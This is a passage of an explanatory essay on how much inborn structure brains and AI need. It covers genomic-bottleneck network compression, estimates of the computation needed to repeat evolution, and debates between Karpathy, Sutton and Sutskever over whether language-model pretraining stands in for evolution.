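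Evolution had no such feedback. Shuvaev and colleagues call theirs Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on what they acquire during life. Learning doesn't rewrite an animal's genes, but Shuvaev and colleagues argue that natural selection can have a similar effect, known as the *Baldwin effect*. If learning a skill quickly helps animals survive, selection favours those that need less and less practice, until the skill is almost inborn. This makes the algorithm's result more plausible as a model of evolution, but not the way the algorithm produces it.

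The count of adjustable numbers also leaves out much of what an embryo has to do. The researchers supplied the layers, the learning rule and each neuron's label. A developing fly has to produce the equivalent of these labels through gradients and each cell's division history.

The brain would need far more compression as well. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of the algorithm's inventors, estimates that the human cortex requires 400,000-fold compression and says that technology can't yet match it. He and his colleagues argue that their method suits large networks because each neuron's label lengthens only slowly as neurons are added, from 10 bits for 800 neurons to 34 bits for the cortex's 10 billion. But label length sets only a minimum size for the small network, which also needs enough units to express useful wiring rules.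 Experiments on digits and video games don't show how many units a cortex would require.

A more basic obstacle is that no artificial network does everything a human brain does in the way a brain does it, so there is no such network to compress. Researchers could instead compress a map of real wiring. Barabási and colleagues report that an earlier version of their model recovered wiring rules for the electrical synapses of *C. elegans*. Doing this for the human brain would require a map of its wiring and a way to tell inborn connections from learned ones.

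### Cell types and chance

Each artificial genome of Shuvaev and colleagues always builds the same network, whereas even genetically identical worms differ in many of their weaker connections. Lachi and colleagues therefore let the genome specify only probabilities. Each neuron belongs to a cell type, and for each pair of types the genome gives an average connection strength and a spread. The strength of each connection is then drawn at random from that distribution. With ten types of sending neuron and ten of receiving neuron, this takes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 numbers, however many neurons the network has.

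With a single cell type, such a genome would produce essentially the random connections that engineers give an untrained network. If every neuron were its own type, the genome would need separate numbers for every connection. Byrnes's picture of the cortex is close to the single-type case, while the fly's sense of smell is much closer to having a type for every neuron. In simulations of running animals, performance at birth declined gradually as the researchers reduced the number of types, then dropped sharply at around 16. This fits Marblestone's suggestion that inborn circuits need many cell types.

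On both digits and photographs, the random version did better than the original algorithm at high compression and worse at low compression. It did worse because the training method penalises a spread close to zero, which prevents the genome from specifying any connection exactly.

Chance differences in wiring could also help a population survive. Lachi and colleagues built 100 networks from one genome and had each control a simulated four-legged animal, first with normal legs and then with longer ones. The networks differed widely in how well they controlled each body. If conditions change suddenly, such a varied population is more likely to include some individuals that can cope. Copying one animal's wiring exactly would reproduce its chance differences along with the inherited design.

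### Copying a module

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to join many copies of one circuit, an arrangement similar to how Mountcastle imagined the cortex. In one task, a network receives a stream of zeros and ones and must report whether the last two contained an odd number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to forty. Each time it succeeds, the researchers add another copy of the circuit to the end of a chain.

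The modules have identical internal connections, but an earlier attempt had shown that the links between modules can't be identical. Each module has 80 neurons, so each link has 6,400 connections, and the 38 links of a full chain have 243,200. When the researchers trained these connections directly, the links had almost nothing in common. When a small network generated the connections instead, the links were very similar from one module to the next, and the number of values to train hardly grew as the chain got longer.

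Both kinds of network solved the task. When the researchers disturbed the connections at random, the generated links held up better if the modules were small. The method's main weakness was its sensitivity to starting values, which made some of the small networks take much longer than others to begin learning. The large network still had to learn its output connections, so this experiment tests an inherited foundation for learning rather than a skill complete at birth.

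Hamidi and colleagues, like the other groups, trained their genome with *gradients*, which are calculations of how a small change in each number would affect the error. Natural selection does not use such calculations. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes an exception, in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) used an evolutionary search to adjust the probabilities of connections between cell types. Their networks of spiking neurons could perform basic computations and control movement without learning. Lachi and colleagues started from this model but changed it so that they could use gradients. Shuvaev and colleagues also chose gradients, because evolution is a slow and inefficient search method.

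## Repeating evolution, or learning from human text instead

Compressing a trained network helps only a designer who already has a good one. Evolution began without one, so a designer without one could try to repeat evolution in a computer by breeding networks and keeping those that learn best. The designer would not have to read the structure out of a genome or a brain. The developers of large language models took an easier route and trained general-purpose networks on what people had already written.

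### Turing's child machine

The idea of breeding a machine that can learn goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so he hoped that something like it would be easy to program. He expected that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

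Turing didn't expect to get the child machine right on the first try. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to heredity, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

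Turing worried even less than Bostrom about the senses. He thought a machine without legs or eyes could still be taught, because Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, had shown that education needs only some way for teacher and pupil to communicate with each other.

Since each version needs an education before anyone can judge it, the cost depends on how much computation the whole search needs.

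### What evolution would cost to repeat

Researchers count computation in operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how many operations it would take to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. They multiplied 10¹⁹ living insects by 10⁵ neurons each, the number they give for a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to account for all other animals. The result is 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Early humans hardly affect the total because there were fewer than 10⁷ of them with 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

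Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about one operation in a model that lumps neurons together, and up to about 10¹⁰ in a model that follows the currents in each branch. With the cheapest model, the total is

10²⁵ neurons × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds × 1 operation per second = 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

With the most detailed model, it is 3 × 10⁵¹. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the speed a computer would need to finish in a year, at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Their own factors give a low end of 10³⁴, not 10³¹.

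Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took a nematode worm as the typical ancestor:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

She also estimated the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, a brain performs 10²⁴ operations. By these rough figures, evolving the human brain took 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one brain uses to grow up and learn.

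The largest published estimate for training a single model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Cotra's figure for evolution is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that figure in 20 to 21 years, since 5²⁰ is about 10¹⁴.

| Computation | Operations | Years of fivefold growth after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain to age 32 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ | Already passed |
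| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| Search for a genome-sized code (Cotra) | 3 × 10³³ | 10 |
| Evolution since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Same, detailed neurons (from Shulman and Bostrom's factors) | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 |

Fivefold growth can't last that long, because much of it comes from higher spending. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom wrote that ordinary computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, hardware would improve about a thousandfold in 20 years, and spending would have to grow by a factor of almost 200 billion to close the rest of the gap. A training run that now costs $100 million would then cost more than 100,000 times the world's annual output. If spending stayed constant, better hardware would take about 96 years to close the gap.

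The third row of the table is Cotra's estimate for a shortcut. Researchers would search for about 750 million numbers, one for each byte of the genome, that specify a brain-sized network, rather than searching among all possible brains. She doubted that anyone could do this soon. Nobody has a code that turns so few numbers into such a capable network, although the artificial genomes of Shuvaev and colleagues are a small start. Training methods also might not work on such a code. She pointed out that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If searching through genomes were enough, it should have cost about $2 million to train a modest-sized network that could learn a new video game within an hour, but as of 2020 nobody had built one.

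### Why the estimate could be too high

Natural selection was not a search for intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same fatal mutations occur repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid most of this waste, but they can't say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. Saving 15 would reduce Cotra's figure to 10²⁶, less than the estimate for training Grok 4.

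Cotra adds that animal populations are as large as their food supply and surroundings allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs. An animal's survival also depends partly on luck, and a designer could test for ability more directly.

Her best evidence is what networks can already do. If evolution performed 10²⁵ operations a second, then AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level, used as much computation as evolution did in a hundredth of a second. Grok 4 used as much as evolution did in 50 seconds. However, AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and Grok 4 learned from human writing. Both started from the products of brains that had already evolved, so they are weaker evidence about a search that starts from nothing.

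### Why it could be too low

The figure of 10⁴¹ covers only brains. Evolving animals also need a world to live in, which would have to be simulated too. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises this problem, and a reply suggests that the animals might only need to play fairly simple games for a very long time. The total depends heavily on how detailed the world must be. Cotra allows each worm's brain 10,000 operations a second, so a world that needed the same amount per worm would double the total. If each worm's world instead needed as much computation as a games console performs, about 10¹³ operations a second, the total would rise a billionfold, to 10⁵⁰.

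Luck is harder to allow for. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million. Its inhabitants would still see that evolution had succeeded, because the other planets have no intelligent life to notice the failures. A designer who repeated Earth's history would then need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ operations in total. Shulman and Bostrom also consider much worse odds, such as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

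Philosophers have not settled whether our own existence is evidence against such odds. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, one that intelligence evolves on every suitable planet and the other that it evolves on only one in a million. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Under either hypothesis, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the odds stay even. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The first hypothesis implies a million times as many observers, so it becomes a million times more likely than the second.

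That would reassure the designer, but self-indication also has consequences that many philosophers dislike. For example, anyone who thinks there is any chance at all that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does.

Other animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. Octopuses can remember, use tools and signal to each other, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Any observer must come from a lineage that evolved intelligence, but these other lineages didn't have to evolve it too. The steps from a simple nervous system to an octopus or a crow therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

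The origin of nervous systems and the step to human-level ability could still have needed great luck. All these animals inherited neurons from their common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. No other branch reached human-level ability, though the first species to do so may prevent others from following. Cotra put the chance that training would need more computation than her evolution estimate at about 10 percent, and thought 25 percent was also defensible. Estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution range from less than Grok 4's training used to more than anyone could ever perform, so engineers can't yet plan for it.

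### Bostrom's guess and what happened instead

Bostrom expected programmers to copy the brain's basic principles once neuroscientists had worked them out, perhaps by 2012, rather than repeat evolution.

His hardware forecast was good. He estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by 2005, and IBM's Summit passed the higher one in 2018.

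Neuroscience was slower. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom mentioned the new Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a small column of cortex within two or three years. Ten years later, the project published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons. It reproduced some patterns of electrical activity but couldn't learn to do anything a rat does.

A breakthrough did come in 2012, but in engineering, when AlexNet beat every rival at naming the objects in photographs. It learned by *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In 1998 Bostrom had given three reasons to doubt this method: it was biologically unrealistic, it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and someone had to supply the right answers.

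This training method is still considered biologically unrealistic, but faster computers and larger data sets dealt with the problem of size. Text largely solved the problem of supplying answers. When a network learns to predict the next word of a sentence, the sentence itself contains the right answer, so every book and web page provides training examples.

Since 2018 developers have trained ever larger transformers in this way, without copying a newborn's wiring, retinal waves or hypothalamus. The design also takes little code to specify. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, a complete program for building a simple chatbot, which is about 8,000 lines long.

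Turing, who hoped for little mechanism and many blank sheets, therefore came closer to the truth than Bostrom, who expected that engineers would have to get the cortical architecture right. But Turing underestimated how much education the machine would need. Cotra calculates that GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading, counting a lifetime as 32 years of nonstop reading. Llama 3 trained on 50 times as much text, or about 5,000 lifetimes.

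### Unfamiliar tasks in 2026

Critics of these models used to argue that they only repeat patterns from their training and fail at anything new. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI handles new problems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at the time scored half a percent.

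By July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent on its standard set-up. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with a different *harness*, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information about its earlier moves remains available to it. OpenAI designed some of that harness's features. The trained network was the same in both cases, so much of the difference came from structure that engineers wrote by hand.

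Results in mathematics improved about as fast. When the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version in September 2026.

Open-ended work is still harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. A later model did about the same on one of the questions.

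These models can therefore cope with some unfamiliar tasks, but they still seem to need far more examples than people do to reach that point. Somebody who has never read a book can work out the rules of a simple game. A teenager can learn to drive with tens of hours of practice, whereas companies that build self-driving cars collect millions of miles of driving. The driving comparison isn't quite fair, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, but sixteen years is still much less than 5,000 lifetimes.

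### Does training on text replace evolution?

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks that *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, plays a role similar to evolution's. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, he gave the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. Language models need a similar head start, and since nobody knows how to rerun evolution, developers train models to imitate documents from the internet, which he calls "crappy evolution".

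In an early project at OpenAI, Karpathy tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task, so it gets almost no reward and learns nothing. In a post that MarketNews reprints, Karpathy calls this the "cold start problem". Today's agents can learn such tasks because they start out as language models.

He qualifies his own comparison. He thinks that imitating documents produces something more like a ghost than an animal, with no equivalent of many old parts of the brain, such as the amygdala. Pretraining also gives a model much knowledge as well as general abilities, and he suspects that the knowledge interferes with those abilities. While he was writing nanochat, AI coding tools kept trying to replace his unusual code with the standard version that was common in their training data. He would like to remove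 most of the knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

Patel objected that, because of the genomic bottleneck, evolution mostly supplies a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but replied that pretraining also builds the ability to learn. A language model that is given a few words of an invented language with their translations can often work out the pattern and translate another word, although none of its connections change. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

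Patel's figures make this part of the comparison more convincing. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and has room to store only about 0.07 bits for each. During a conversation, it keeps about 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. Training is slow and retains very little of each example, but it produced a model that learns quickly during a conversation and retains far more, much as evolution produced animals that learn. Unlike an animal, the model starts afresh with each conversation. Karpathy points out that it has no counterpart to sleep, when people seem to turn the day's events into lasting memories.

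### Borrowed from people, or never needed?

Human writing, like the recordings from a child's head camera, may already contain the effects of inborn drives. People fear heights, enjoy gossip and notice faces, and they write about these things. A model that learns to predict novels has to learn what people find frightening or embarrassing, but it doesn't need a circuit that produces fear. If this explanation is right, language models don't show that inborn structure is unnecessary, because they learn from text written by people who have it.

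This explanation fits the early mistakes of language models. Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters learned grammar well but often made mistakes about facts people rarely write down, such as that a piano is hard to lift. The explanation is hard to test on the largest models because nearly all their training data comes from people.

A machine that succeeded without any human examples would be better evidence that inborn structure was never needed. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, and beat the strongest programs of the time. But a computer can simulate chess perfectly and determine immediately who has won, whereas nobody can supply a complete set of rules for raising a family or running a shop.

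AI researcher Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument for general methods. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into machines, and keep losing to search and learning, which are simpler and use more computation. George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company comma, applied this to cars in *Where the bitter lesson ends* (geohot, 2024). He argues that human DNA contains nothing about traffic cones, so a car's software shouldn't either. He then asks why programmers shouldn't also evolve what is in the DNA instead of writing it by hand, since evolution is itself a search. That would avoid hand-coding, but it brings back the problem of how much computation it would take to repeat evolution.

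Sutton doesn't think language models support his position. In September 2025 he told Patel that they are a dead end because they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, they have no goal in the world, so they can't learn from events there that they were wrong. According to the summary *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he thinks infants learn mainly by trying things, not by imitation, and that learning from examples of the right behaviour doesn't occur in nature.

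Karpathy replied that Sutton's ideal, a single algorithm that learns everything from experience, doesn't describe animals either, because they inherit so much. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* complains that Sutton takes infants as his model of intelligence, while Patel was asking about science and engineering. Patel later argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts only one word. He compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but can still power the start of a civilisation.

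Developers have also moved some way towards Sutton's approach. After pretraining, they now have models attempt many problems in mathematics and programming, and strengthen whatever led to a correct answer. Karpathy thinks this wastes most of the experience, because a long attempt is judged only once, and every step in a successful attempt gets credit, including the mistakes. He doubts that people learn to think this way. Zvi disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, though mainly because the idea that they do helps him predict how people behave.

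### Is the learning rule what is missing?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He accepted that evolution may have prepared people to see and move. But he argued that mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from few examples. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning in general.

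Sutskever's argument doesn't make the genome less important, because a learning rule is inborn structure too. If he is right, engineers need to copy only a small, general part of that inborn structure, and detailed wiring for particular skills matters less. His evidence isn't conclusive. People invented mathematics and programming languages and kept the forms that human brains could learn, so these skills can be new and still suit brain circuits that evolved earlier.

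Sutskever also described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever suggested that people use emotions to judge whether they are doing well long before they know the final result. This would help them learn from fewer attempts, and would make inborn drives part of the explanation too.

Sutskever later clarified that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen from almost nothing to 62.7 percent, so models have become much better at tasks they haven't seen before. But outsiders don't know how many similar games the companies used in training, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models have also begun to learn from as few examples as people do.
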